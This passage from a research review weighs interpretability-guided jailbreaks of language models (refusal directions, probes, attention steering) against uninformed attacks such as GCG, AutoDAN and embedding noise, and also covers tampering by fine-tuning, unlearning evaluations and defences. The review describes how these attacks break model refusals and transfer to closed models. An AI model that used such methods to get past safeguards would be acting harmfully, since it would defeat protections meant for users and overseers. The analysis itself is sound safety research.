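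This is hard to reconcile with the hijacking explanation. Sharpening gives more weight to the tokens that already score highest, while Ben-Tov and colleagues' defence turns down the strongest contributions. If a suffix dominated by having the highest attention scores, sharpening should have helped the attack. Perhaps the suffix dominates without having the highest scores, because a token's contribution depends on what a head takes from it as well as on its attention weight. Or perhaps GCG is so fragile that almost any change to attention disrupts it.

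GCG may fail against this defence because its search is harder, not because working suffixes have become rare. GCG relies on gradients, and sharpened attention makes them smaller. In the example, the weight changes with its score at a rate of w(1 − w)/T, which is 0.20 at T = 1 and 0.03 at T = 0.2. Adding an attack that uses no gradients would help to rule out this explanation.

*AttentionSwitch* tests its defence against PAIR and an adaptive GCG attack, which optimises suffixes directly against the defended model. The defence did better than the others in the comparison under both attacks, except on Gemma-3 under adaptive GCG. There it scored 97.02% and the rival defence DDPO scored 97.45%, which is practically a tie.

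*AttentionSwitch* also suggests that a more careful way of choosing and scaling heads may add only a little protection. Its full method chooses the heads and learns their scaling together, and adjusts the scaling dynamically. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rejected 99.57% of 2,115 harmful prompts from nine attacks. A simpler version that chose the heads first and then used fixed scaling rejected 98.01%, with the same rate of mistaken refusals. Both versions learned from only 15 harmful and 15 clean prompts and scaled 20% of the heads. However, these rates are not from the adaptive tests, and the difference might be larger against an attacker who can search against the defence.

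The token positions where a defence acts may matter more than how finely it selects. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) proves that correcting the activations at the last token alone does not, in general, keep out adversarial information from earlier suffix positions. The correction repairs only the last token's term in the sum of contributions, so in the next layer every other suffix token still adds its own. The disturbed tokens can also alter the attention weights. A second theorem shows that applying the same correction across a window of positions controls both effects, as long as the window covers every position the attacker uses.

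Ben-Tov and colleagues' method is not a correction of this kind, because it works on the incoming contributions themselves. It has a related gap, though, since everything below the cutoff passes through at full strength. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tries to close such gaps by training the model instead of filtering its attention. The method takes a plain harmful request and the same request inside a jailbreak, compares the two from the end backwards, and finds the longest run of tokens they share. This is usually about six template tokens, including the first tokens of the model's reasoning. Training then pushes the activations at those tokens towards what they would be for the plain request. A second term in the loss covers ordinary requests, to limit the damage to normal use:

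total loss = loss on harmful requests + λ × loss on benign requests

where λ sets how much the second term counts. These are almost the same tokens through which suffixes act in Gemma2-2B. The training makes no assumption about where in the prompt the adversarial text lies or how it is spread out, so an attacker gains nothing merely by moving the effect from a few strong tokens to many weak ones.

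## Comparisons of attack search with and without internal knowledge

Besides Ben-Tov and colleagues, several groups have built jailbreaks based on an explanation of refusal and compared them with attacks that don't use one. Their gains range from about 80 percentage points to less than zero, and much of the variation comes from their choice of uninformed attack.

### Two ways to calculate uplift

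Take one model, one set of harmful requests and one judge. Let S(a, B) be the success rate that attack a reaches with budget B, and let C(a, s) be the budget it needs to reach success rate s. Let g be an attack guided by an explanation of refusal, and let U be the set of all attacks that use no such explanation. Then

uplift in success at budget B = S(g, B) − the highest S(u, B) for any u in U

uplift in cost at success rate s = (the lowest C(u, s) for any u in U) ÷ C(g, s)

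The first formula gives a result in percentage points, and the second gives a ratio. A ratio of 3 means the explanation cuts the search effort to a third, and a ratio below 1 means the attacker would have done better without it. If no uninformed attack reaches s, the ratio is undefined and only the first formula applies.

The right budget depends on the target, since attacking a downloaded model mostly uses computing time and attacking a hosted model mostly uses messages. Guided search also requires someone to collect prompts and record activations beforehand, though an attacker with many requests can spread that work over all of them.

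Researchers can't run every attack in U, so they subtract the best result from the few they ran, which can't be higher than the true maximum. Apart from chance, a published gain is therefore at least as large as the attack's uplift. It may still understate how much the explanation could help, because a badly designed guided attack can fail to use good information.

Many studies instead keep the search the same and change only the quantity it optimises. This isolates what the explanation adds to that search, but it doesn't measure uplift. An explanation might improve a poor search and still leave it behind a better search that uses no explanation.

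### Changing only the scoring signal

*Refusal Before Decoding* (Collu, Conte et al., 2026) made the cleanest comparison of this kind. It started from AutoDAN, a search that makes many reworded copies of a hand-written jailbreak, keeps the copies that score best and repeats. AutoDAN normally scores a copy by how likely the model is to begin its reply by complying. The modified version instead used a probe that predicts refusal from activations partway through the model, so the remaining layers don't have to run. Both versions had the same number of candidates and the same iteration limit.

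They tested 100 requests on each of three models. One was Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, an odd target because the Qwen3Guard family is built to label unsafe content. The ranges below cover the probes they tried.

| Model | Hand-written jailbreak, no search | AutoDAN | Probe-guided search | Seconds per iteration, AutoDAN | Seconds per iteration, probe-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 34% | 100% | 92–100% | 0.69 | 0.32–0.58 |
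| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 4% | 87% | 82–96% | 0.80 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 0% | 89% | 28–82% | 17.44 | 1.47–8.18 |

Among the cases with similar success rates, the largest reduction in time per iteration was 72%, on the 27-billion-parameter model. Each iteration took 4.79 seconds instead of 17.44, and the attack succeeded on 82% of requests instead of 89%. With 100 requests, a seven-point gap could be due to chance.

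That reduces the resources used per iteration by a factor of about 3.6, but it does not yet establish an uplift in efficiency. The formula uses the total resources needed to reach a given success rate, so the guided search would save nothing if it took 3.6 times as many iterations. Collu and colleagues warn that their efficiency estimates are imprecise because AutoDAN's running time and iteration count vary so much. The figure also excludes the resources needed to build the probes, for which they assembled almost 10,000 labelled prompts.

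They then ran the search backwards, keeping the candidates that the probe rated most likely to trigger a refusal. The success rate should have fallen sharply if the probe had been guiding the search, but it stayed between 89% and 99% on the two smaller models. Rewording a prompt many times and judging the results was evidently enough, regardless of which candidates the probe favored.

Collu and colleagues think that the probe matters more on larger models. The 27-billion-parameter model gives some support for this, since success there depended strongly on which layer the probe read. But that is one model, and they didn't run the backward search on it. Even there, plain AutoDAN succeeded at least as often, and the probe only made the search faster.

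Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, report much larger gains. They adapted GCG's search to move the request's activations into a region where the model complies, instead of aiming for a particular opening to the reply. They defined that region in three ways, using probes, the refusal direction, or the attention heads that seem to carry refusal. The 80–95% success rate in the abstract is for the best of the three on each model.

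| Model | Plain request | GCG | Probes | Refusal direction | Attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12% | 85% | 91% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 6% | 88% | 53% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 80% | 40% | 28% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 53% | 84% | 54% | 34% |

The gap between the probe and refusal-direction columns is hard to explain by internal knowledge alone. Winninger and colleagues show that the probe and the refusal direction define nearly the same region, yet the probe search did 30 to 40 points better on three of the models. They suspect that they set up the refusal-direction search badly and were still investigating. If so, implementation details affect the results in this table about as much as the choice between GCG and a guided attack.

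The attention column provides even weaker evidence. Its figures for the Llama and Gemma models count several attempts per request, so the true rates are lower. On Qwen, targeting randomly chosen heads in the last layers worked equally well, so Winninger and colleagues discarded the result and suggested that almost any disturbance might jailbreak that model.

They also claim an advantage in speed. They jailbroke the smallest Llama model in 14 seconds, and they say existing methods often fail or take hours. Their table of success rates doesn't include GCG's running time, so it can't settle either formula. Many of the attacked models began talking about bombs and then wrote harmless Python classes named "Bomb". Keyword matching would have counted these responses as successes, so the researchers added a chat-model judge and checked ambiguous cases by hand.

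Cahyono compared STEER with an uninformed baseline that disguises random words. The averages given earlier used only that comparison, but Cahyono also ran GCG. Against the better of the two baselines in each of the 18 combinations of model and test set, STEER's lead averages about 15 points. The lead was about 5 points for Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, where both baselines already did well, and about 26 for Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek model, where both did badly. It also appeared early. After a single change to the prompt, STEER had succeeded on 74% of requests to the DeepSeek model, compared with 38% for random choice.

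STEER and its twin got the same number of replies from the target, but between replies STEER could also score up to 88 candidate rewordings using the model's internals. This scoring takes little compute on a downloaded model. It is the advantage that internal access gives, so it belongs in the comparison, as long as readers don't assume the two methods used equal computing time.

### A worked calculation

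*Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tests each of two existing searches, GCG and AutoDAN, with and without an added objective of suppressing the refusal direction. The researchers built every attack on a Llama 3 model and then tried it on closed GPT models. Each figure below is the share of 50 new requests on which one fixed string succeeded.

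| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 2% | 2% | 0% | 20% |
| AutoDAN | 56% | 60% | 14% | 72% |
| GCG with the refusal direction | 22% | 22% | 30% | 86% |
| AutoDAN with the refusal direction | 76% | 86% | 52% | 90% |
| **Best guided minus best unguided, in points** | **20** | **26** | **38** | **18** |

For GPT-4o, the best guided attack succeeded on 76% of requests and the best unguided attack in the table on 56%:

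uplift in success = 76 − max(2, 56) = 20 points

With GCG as the only baseline, the reported difference would have been 76 − 2 = 74 points. The guided attack is the same in both calculations.

Fifty requests is a small sample. If the two rates are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.76 × 0.24 / 50 + 0.56 × 0.44 / 50) ≈ 0.093

or about 9 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 38 points. The gain on GPT-4o is probably real but could be very small. It helps that the guided version won on all four models.

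The refusal direction didn't always help. Huang and colleagues also attacked two open models that their developers had retrained to resist jailbreaks. On the Mistral model, adding the refusal direction lowered AutoDAN's success rate from 70% to 56%, while the guided version of GCG reached 90%. In their tests, SCAV, an older attack that uses a model's internal safety signals, did slightly better on GPT-4 than their own attack (54% against 52%).

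All of this uplift is relative to the attacks that Huang and colleagues chose. An uninformed attacker might have been able to do better than 56% against GPT-4o.

### How strong is the best uninformed attack?

GCG is the usual baseline, and it does badly on exactly the models where guided attacks look best. Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, put several kinds of attack side by side on eight open models, using 159 requests from HarmBench. One of them was SAA, a simple adaptive attack that combines a fixed template with a suffix found by random search. It needs no gradients and no theory of refusal. On Llama-3-8B, the results were:

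| Attack | What it changes | Success on Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | the prompt | 1.9% |
| SAA | the prompt | 91.2% |
| Removing one refusal direction | the model | 15.1% |
| Removing several refusal directions | the model | 88.1% |

Removing several directions scored 86 points higher than GCG but three points lower than SAA. Removing a single direction did far worse than SAA. Across all eight models, it beat the better of the two prompt attacks only twice, by three and six points.

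The several-direction method beat the better of the two prompt attacks, GCG and SAA, on all of the other seven models. On six of them the margin was between 1 and 12 points. On the seventh, a Mistral model with a defence against jailbreaks, the method reached 25.8% while GCG and SAA stayed below 2%. Even this larger gap may disappear against a stronger baseline. Huang and colleagues attacked a Mistral model with the same defence and found that AutoDAN prompts written for Llama 3 worked on 70% of requests, though they used different requests and a different judge.

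Piras and colleagues note that their comparison mixes different settings. The prompt attacks run a new search for each request, while an edit to the model, once made, applies to every request. The edit also took a search: to choose which directions to remove, they tried hundreds of combinations and kept the one that produced the most harmful replies, which took about eight hours on one graphics card per model. Part of the method's success therefore comes from trial and error. They also failed to reproduce Arditi and colleagues' result for removing one direction from Llama-2-7B, measuring 0% attack success where the original paper had 22.6%.

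GCG can also improve without interpretability. Some suffixes built for one request work on many others, as in Ben-Tov and colleagues' data. Huang and colleagues used this by building 50 suffixes and keeping the most successful one, which raised GCG's success from 34% to 88% on Llama 2 and from 2% to 18% on Llama 3. The same selection raised GCG's best transfer rates on three older open models to between 82% and 94%. Without this selection, GCG guided by the refusal direction had transfer rates between 82% and 90% on the same three models.

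They traced the effect partly to luck, since repeated runs of the same search gave suffixes of very different quality. A single run of GCG is therefore a noisy and low baseline. Selecting the best of 50 suffixes by trying each on 50 requests takes 2,500 replies from the target, which is trivial on a downloaded model but conspicuous on a hosted one.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the best source on uninformed attacks against hosted models. Its system uses AI agents to turn jailbreak papers into working code. The team rebuilt 30 attacks that don't need a model's weights and ran them all on ten models with the same requests and the same judge.

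Attacks that did well on one model often failed on another. On GPT-5.1, the newest hosted model tested, the 30 attacks succeeded on an average of 29.5% of requests, with six at 0% and the best at 94%. On OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, half the attacks scored 0% and the average was 9.1%, but one reached 82%. The uplift formula subtracts the best attack's success rate, not the average. A guided attack on GPT-5.1 could therefore have an uplift of at most six points, and one that scored 60% would have an uplift of −34 points, even though 60% is about twice the average.

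In a separate test by Fang and colleagues, one of the 30 attacks, which sends a single crafted prompt per request and involves no search, succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o. Subtracting that from Huang and colleagues' 76% gives an uplift of −22 points, instead of the 20 in the worked calculation. The judges and samples of requests differ, and OpenAI may have updated GPT-4o between the two studies, so −22 is only a rough figure. Still, it seems safe to conclude that an attacker who wanted answers from GPT-4o had easier options than using an explanation of refusal.

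Fang and colleagues' system also shows how much success rates can vary when researchers rebuild each other's attacks. The rebuilt attacks' rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 points on average, with extremes of −16 and +20. A five-point lead over a figure copied from another paper is therefore weak evidence that an attack is better. Rebuilding an attack took 28 minutes on average, so researchers have much less excuse for comparing a new attack only with GCG.

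AI agents can also design the attacks. *Claudini* (2026) describes a loop in which agents such as Claude Code propose new white-box attack algorithms, test them and build on the results with no human involved. The target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight safety model from OpenAI. On held-out requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the agents' best attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time, while none of more than 30 existing methods exceeded 50%.

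A gain of 30 points is larger than most gains from explanations of refusal, and the loop achieved it by following measured success. It isn't a perfect example of an uninformed attack, since the agents could study existing methods and might have picked up ideas from interpretability. *AutoRISE* (2026) applies a similar loop to programs that write jailbreak prompts. A coding agent edits the program, a fixed test runs it on several models, and the agent keeps the edit if the score improves. The agent also sees which techniques worked on which models and reads three judges' reasons for their verdicts. This gives it a good deal of information about why an attack fails, drawn from the models' replies and not from their internals.

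*Claudini* argues that this kind of automated search should be the minimum standard for testing a defence. It would be an equally sensible baseline for guided attacks. If agents could build a better attack in the time researchers spend locating a refusal direction, the direction has given the attacker no advantage on that target.

### Transfer to closed models

Huang and colleagues offer the strongest evidence that an explanation taken from an open model helps against closed ones. Besides the four GPT models in the table, a single string built on Llama 3 succeeded on 54% of requests to o1-mini, 66% to o3-mini and 90% to DeepSeek's reasoning model. They published no results from a search without internal knowledge for these three models, so we can't calculate the uplift.

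On HarmBench, a second set of requests that differ from the ones used to build the attacks, success was 73% on GPT-4o-mini and 43% on o1-mini. Allowing 50 different strings per request instead of one raised these to 85% and 71%. The extra attempts, which require no knowledge of the model, added 28 points on o1-mini, more than the refusal direction added on GPT-4o.

Cahyono's transfer test shows a smaller gain that is harder to trust. On GPT-4o-mini, STEER beat GCG by six points overall, with leads of 10 points on HarmBench, 5 on AdvBench and 3.5 on JailbreakBench. STEER came first in 14 of 18 combinations, so the lead is probably not due to chance. But Cahyono's figures for the full method on Llama-3-8B differ by three to five points between the main results and a later experiment, a gap nearly as large as the lead.

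Comparing the two studies suggests that the absolute success rates mean little. Both transferred GCG attacks to GPT-4o-mini using requests from AdvBench, but Huang and colleagues measured 2% and Cahyono 26.9%. Huang and colleagues used a fixed string for all requests, built on one open model, while Cahyono built an attack for each request and averaged over six open models. STEER's 32.0% on AdvBench beats Cahyono's GCG but is well below the 60% that Huang and colleagues got from plain AutoDAN.

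Collu and colleagues tested transfer only between their three open models. Probe-guided prompts sometimes transferred better than AutoDAN's. Prompts built on the 4-billion-parameter model, for example, worked on up to 38% of requests to the 27-billion-parameter one, compared with 15% for AutoDAN. Prompts guided by other probes did worse than AutoDAN's, and some worked on only 4% or 5% of requests. Someone attacking a closed model would have to guess which probe to use, or query the model to find out.

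### Four checks on each study

The studies can be judged by whether the guided and unguided attacks had the same budget, whether the unguided attack was the strongest available, how large and recent the models were, and whether the guided attack worked on models whose internals the attacker can't access.

| Study | Equal budget | Strongest baseline | Size and age of the models | Transfer to closed models |
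|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winninger and colleagues | Not shown; the table gives no running times | No, GCG only | 1–3 billion parameters, from 2024 | No closed target in the main results |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes, 50 strings per method | No, GCG and AutoDAN; simpler prompts did better on GPT-4o | Llama 3 as the source, closed targets up to early 2025 | Yes, gains of 18 to 38 points |
| Collu and colleagues | Yes, apart from training the probes | No, AutoDAN only | 3–27 billion parameters, the largest from 2026 | Tested between open models only |
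| Cahyono | Same number of replies, more computation | No, GCG and random word choice | 7–9 billion parameters, mostly 2024 and 2025 | Yes, a gain of 6 points on one model |
| Piras and colleagues | No, edits compared with prompts | Closest, because it includes SAA | 3–14 billion parameters, from 2023 and 2024 | Impossible, since the method edits the model |

None of the five comparisons passes every check, and the most serious failures are on the baseline check. When researchers included a strong uninformed attack, the uplift in success from internal knowledge was only a few points on most models and negative on Llama-3-8B. When they included only GCG, the uplift could be as large as 80 points. The evidence for Ben-Tov and colleagues' attention-guided attack has the same weakness, because they compared it only with GCG.

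The case that internal knowledge makes attack search faster is stronger. Collu and colleagues' probe saved time on every model, and Winninger and colleagues reported a time of 14 seconds, which is fast. But few attackers would be stopped by the time ordinary AutoDAN takes, which was already under a second per iteration on the small models and 17 seconds on the largest, using four rented graphics cards. The saving is more useful to developers, who may need to generate thousands of jailbreaks to train a model against them, a use that Collu and colleagues also suggest.

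The size and age of the tested models limit what these results imply for current systems. Guided attacks helped most on models that GCG rarely jailbroke, so knowing how refusal works may become more useful if stronger models resist all known uninformed attacks. The result on the defended Mistral model hints at this, as does Collu and colleagues' finding on their largest model. But Fang and colleagues still found an uninformed attack that worked on 94% of requests to GPT-5.1, and none of the five studies tried its guided attack on a hosted model released after early 2025.

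Attacks also become less effective against newer models. In Fang and colleagues' tests, TAP, an automated black-box search published in 2023, succeeded on 86% of requests to GPT-4o and on none to GPT-5.1. Nobody knows whether attacks based on the refusal direction lose effectiveness in the same way, though the direction might remain useful longer than any particular wording. Fang and colleagues could test this with little extra work by adding prompts built from a current open model's refusal direction to their 30 attacks and running them all on the newest hosted models.

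## Tests that perturb the embeddings and activations of open-weight models

Most of the attacks compared so far produce text, which an attacker can send to any chat model. Someone who has a model's weights can instead run it on their own machine and change any number in the calculation, including the embeddings of the prompt (an embedding-space attack) and the activations in later layers (a latent-space attack). An explanation of refusal may be less useful to them because they have many other ways to get a harmful answer.

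### What each level of access allows

| Access | What the person can change | Attacks this allows | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text interface | The text of the conversation | Hand-written prompts, black-box search, suffixes built on another model | Filter messages, suspend accounts, retrain the model |
| A provider's fine-tuning service | The training examples, and through them the weights | Fine-tuning that weakens refusal | Screen the examples, test the resulting model |
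| Weights, used to alter a single run | Embeddings and activations | Embedding-space and latent-space attacks, erasing a refusal direction | Nothing |
| Weights, used to alter the model | The weights | Fine-tuning, editing, deleting neurons | Nothing |

A person with the weights can do everything in the last two rows, and can also leave out the system prompt and classifiers that a company puts around a hosted model. A fine-tuning service gives outsiders some of the same power. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), attacks through such services can compromise a model's safety without access to its weights.

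*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same threat applies to closed models whose weights leak. It also notes that Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release did not include tampering, although anyone who downloaded the models could tamper with them.

### Attacks on embeddings since 2024

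In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) made an early case for studying embedding attacks. Researchers had concentrated on text attacks because services such as ChatGPT accepted little else, and had largely ignored what an attacker could do with full access to an open model. Schwinn and colleagues left the weights unchanged and used gradients to optimise extra input vectors, which they placed after the harmful request.

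They tested the attack on four open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters. When they optimised vectors separately for each request, all four models gave at least one compliant reply to nearly every request. Llama 2 complied with 68.5% of requests when they counted a single reply, and with 100% when they counted any reply during the search. Vectors optimised on half of the requests also worked on nearly all of the other half, under the same more lenient count.

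These rates come from keyword matching, so they may be too high. Scores from a toxic-language classifier also rose significantly for three of the models, so the attacks did change what the models wrote. But Schwinn and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were correct.

In October 2026, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues compared this attack with several that use an explanation of refusal, in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*. They ran the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench on six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and counted a request as a success if any of its replies was unsafe. A chat model judged the replies, and the researchers read every one it flagged.

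The paper's own attack adds random noise to the prompt's embeddings and tries again until the model gives an unsafe reply. It uses no gradients and no explanation of refusal. Two of the six models complied with nearly everything even without an attack, so the table averages them separately.

| Attack | Uses an explanation of refusal | Four models that often refuse | Two models that rarely refuse |
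|---|---|---|---|
| None, 20 tries | No | 23% | 98% |
| Improved version of GCG | No | 66% | 94% |
| Optimised embeddings, as in Schwinn and colleagues | No | 79% | 85% |
| Blending in activations from a harmless request | Yes | 46% | 91% |
| Deleting neurons linked to refusal | Yes | 92% | 90% |
| Removing a refusal direction | Yes | 94% | 94% |
| Random noise in the embeddings | No | 100% | 100% |

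On the two models that rarely refuse, every attack except the noise did worse than asking 20 times without an attack. Dubey and colleagues observed that the other attacks tend to produce the same kind of reply on every run, so they gain little from repetition.

The comparison slightly favours the noise, because seven requests on one model needed more than 20 tries, including one that needed 160, while the other attacks stopped at 20. With every attack limited to 20 tries, the noise averages 98% on the four models that often refuse, four points ahead of removing a refusal direction. That lead may depend on what counts as unsafe. The paper's table of successes that only the noise achieved has eight examples, and seven are requests for personalised medical plans or investment recommendations, where a judge might call almost any answer unsafe. The paper also lists clearly dangerous requests elsewhere.

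Still, by the uplift formula, the best attack that uses an explanation of refusal scored four points below the best one that doesn't. Refusal in these small models seems fragile enough that untargeted noise often breaks it, as Winninger and colleagues suspected of a small Qwen model. Dubey and colleagues tested no model with more than 9 billion parameters, so the noise may work less well on larger ones.

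### Why these perturbations match no text

A model stores its embeddings in a table with one row per token, and typed text can only supply vectors from that table. An attacker who sets the vectors directly can use any values, and almost all possible vectors are not in the table.

Suppose a model has three tokens with the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and it complies if the two numbers of the last input vector add up to at least 2. An attacker who can set the vector directly chooses (1.5, 1.5), which adds up to 3. The closest tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which each add up to only 1, so replacing the vector with either restores the refusal. Some of the many token combinations in a longer prompt may also produce compliance, but the attacker has to find them with a separate search over text. The theorem by Mishra and colleagues is similar but applies to later layers.

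The vectors also have no meaning in other models, because each model learns its own embedding table, often with rows of a different length. Text transfers better because every model accepts it as input. An attacker also can't enter a vector into a hosted model that accepts only text.

Images may be a partial exception, because an image is a grid of numbers that an attacker can adjust in small steps. Schwinn and colleagues cite earlier work, which found that models accepting both text and images are easier to attack through images. An attacker would still need to build the image on an open model, and it might not transfer to the target model.

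Schwinn et al. and Dubey et al. tested only open models, so neither study provides a rate of transfer to closed models. Dubey et al. say their technique currently works only on open-weight models. They suggest that companies could use it to cheaply generate unsafe replies for training the safeguards of closed models.

### Testing whether a dangerous ability is still there

Evaluators can use the same perturbations to test whether safety training has removed an ability or only made it harder to reach. Che and colleagues compare this approach with structural engineering, where buildings must withstand several times the load engineers expect. A search over prompts can only establish that a model is at least as dangerous as the worst reply it found. Attacks on the model's internals search a larger space, so they can reveal failures that the prompts missed.

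This matters most for unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget something. Schwinn and colleagues asked 55 questions about the Harry Potter books to a version of Llama 2 trained to forget them. The original model answered 34.5% correctly, and the unlearned version answered 3.6%. With the best embedding attack, the unlearned version gave the right answer at least once for 30.9% of the questions.

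The attack contributed only a little to this result, because sampling 100 replies per question without it reached 27.8%. The original model also had only one try per question. To tell how many answers came from repeated guessing, researchers would need to test a model that had never been trained on the books. The second benchmark, TOFU, partly avoids this problem because its facts are invented, so a model can learn them only from the benchmark. On TOFU, a score for word overlap with the correct answers rose from 0.26–0.28 to at least 0.49.

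An evaluator also has to make sure the attack itself doesn't supply the answer. An embedding vector contains thousands of numbers, which is more than enough to encode the answer to one question. Che and colleagues therefore optimised a single perturbation on 64 questions and tested it on others, so it could not contain the test answers.

They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget hazardous biology, and saved the model at several stages of training, which gave them 65 models in all. They then attacked each model with five kinds of text attack and six kinds of tampering. The tampering included embedding and latent perturbations, fine-tuning, and pruning (deleting the least important weights). WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of dual-use biology, measured what each model still knew. To compare the methods, they computed an unlearning score:

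score = ([W(M) − W(M′)] − [U(M) − U(M′)]) / (W(M) − W(random))

M is the original model and M′ is the one trained to forget. W is accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and W(random) is the accuracy from random guessing, which is 0.25 with four options. U is general ability, averaged over three benchmarks, with half the weight on one that tests written answers. A score of 1 means that M′ does no better than guessing on hazardous biology questions and has lost no general ability.

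The best method, representation rerouting, trains the model to produce unrelated activations on hazardous topics. It lowered W from 0.70 to 0.26 and U from 0.6525 to 0.6425, so its score was (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45 ≈ 0.96. The table shows how this method and three others performed under attack.

| Model | Accuracy on hazardous biology | After the best text attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
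| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper-resistant training (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering recovered about nine tenths of the accuracy that representation rerouting had removed, although text attacks alone would have made the defense look almost perfect. TAR resisted tampering, but it also cut the model's score on the benchmark of written answers from 0.78 to 0.12.

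Fine-tuning was especially effective at bringing the knowledge back. A single training step on harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Such papers could hardly have supplied that much of the missing knowledge, so the methods had mostly hidden it rather than removed it. The fine-tuning that used hazardous texts is weaker evidence of this, because it could have taught the models hazardous biology again.

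Che and colleagues also asked whether tampering predicts how well a model will resist text attacks its evaluators haven't seen. If it does, developers of closed models could use it too, because they can perturb their models internally even though outsiders can't. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best text attack. The success of embedding and latent perturbations also correlated with the success of text attacks.

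The UK AI Security Institute then ran attacks that the rest of the team couldn't see. Fine-tuning matched or beat these attacks on 60 of the 65 models, but the success of embedding and latent perturbations now correlated only weakly with theirs. Many of the models were successive versions from the same training run, so they aren't independent evidence. Nine further versions of Llama 3, most of them trained to refuse more robustly, were too few to show a reliable correlation between the two kinds of attack. Fine-tuning therefore looks like a better warning of a model's worst behaviour than embedding or latent perturbations. If none of these attacks recovers an ability, the model may still have it, since a stronger attack might succeed.

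Developers can also train a model to keep refusing under such perturbations, an approach called latent adversarial training.

### What an attacker who can fine-tune gains from an explanation

Schwinn and colleagues presented embedding attacks as an alternative to fine-tuning that takes less compute. After 50 steps of fine-tuning, Llama 2 complied with 88.8% of held-out requests. The embedding attack reached the same rate after 30 steps and 93.6% after 90, used less memory and needed no harmful examples.

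Later results favour fine-tuning. Che and colleagues counted the forward passes (which compute an output) and backward passes (which compute gradients) that each attack needed.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 5,120 to 25,600 | 10 to 50 |
| Automated rewording, similar to PAIR | 1,920 | 0 |
| Embedding or latent perturbation | 600 | 600 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 to 16 | 1 to 16 |

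The number of tokens per pass varied, so the ratios are rough, and the listed settings include some fine-tuning runs of up to 50 steps. Even so, fine-tuning needed far fewer passes than the perturbations.

It also did more harm. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open models and searched 40 settings for each attack on each model. It kept the setting with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. A model that scored 45% could therefore fall no lower than 40.5%.

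Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples reached an average score of 0.82 out of 1, or 0.81 when only a small add-on to the weights was trained. Jailbreak-tuning, which teaches the model to give in to a particular kind of jailbreak, reached 0.84. The embedding attack raised scores only mildly on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Schwinn and colleagues relied on keyword matching instead of this judge, which probably explains part of the disagreement with their results.

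Neither *TamperBench* nor Che and colleagues tested removing the refusal direction, and Dubey and colleagues did not test fine-tuning. Removal and fine-tuning each did better than optimised embeddings, but in different studies, so the results don't show which of the two works better on the same model with the same judge.

Removal seems to save attackers preparation. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that it takes minutes on consumer hardware. Fine-tuning usually needs examples of harmful replies and removal does not, though the paper also cites a recent fine-tuning method that starts from a single unlabelled prompt. Fine-tuning may also need several attempts to find good settings, as the 40 trials in *TamperBench* suggest. Refined versions of removal, such as Piras and colleagues' search for several directions, lose some of the advantage. These studies measured computation and data,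 not the skill required. They are evidence that removal is more convenient for an attacker who can already fine-tune, but not that it lets that attacker ultimately get more from the model.

Removal may also do less damage than fine-tuning to the model's other abilities, which barely changed in the tests by Arditi and colleagues. When Hossain and colleagues chose the most harmful setting with no limit on lost accuracy, fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. Such a model complies readily, but its answers are less likely to be useful. With the limit in place, fine-tuning still raised the StrongREJECT scores of every model they tested, so a careful attacker can avoid most of the damage.

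## Defence experiments built on the same findings

Before releasing a model, developers can modify the internals that attackers exploit, and they can monitor those internals while the model runs. They have spread out or disguised the refusal signal, trained models to keep refusing without it, and built detectors that check activations for signs of harm. Such a defence is evidence that defenders gain from the research only if developing it required the finding about refusal, it still works against attackers who know about it, and it leaves the model useful to everyone else.

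### Training a model to refuse without its refusal signal

Adversarial training attacks a model during training and teaches it to resist. Running a jailbreak search each time takes a great deal of computing, and one method that did so with GCG needed 2,566 forward passes per training step. Latent adversarial training disturbs the activations instead. It looks for the disturbance δ that does most to make the model comply, then adjusts the weights θ so that the model refuses anyway:

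minimise over θ the average, over harmful requests x, of [the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of −log P(refusal | H(x) + δ)]

H(x) stands for the activations the request produces, and ε limits the size of the disturbance δ. The search for δ uses gradients but no theory of refusal. Stephen Casper and colleagues described the method in March 2024, before Arditi and colleagues published their paper.

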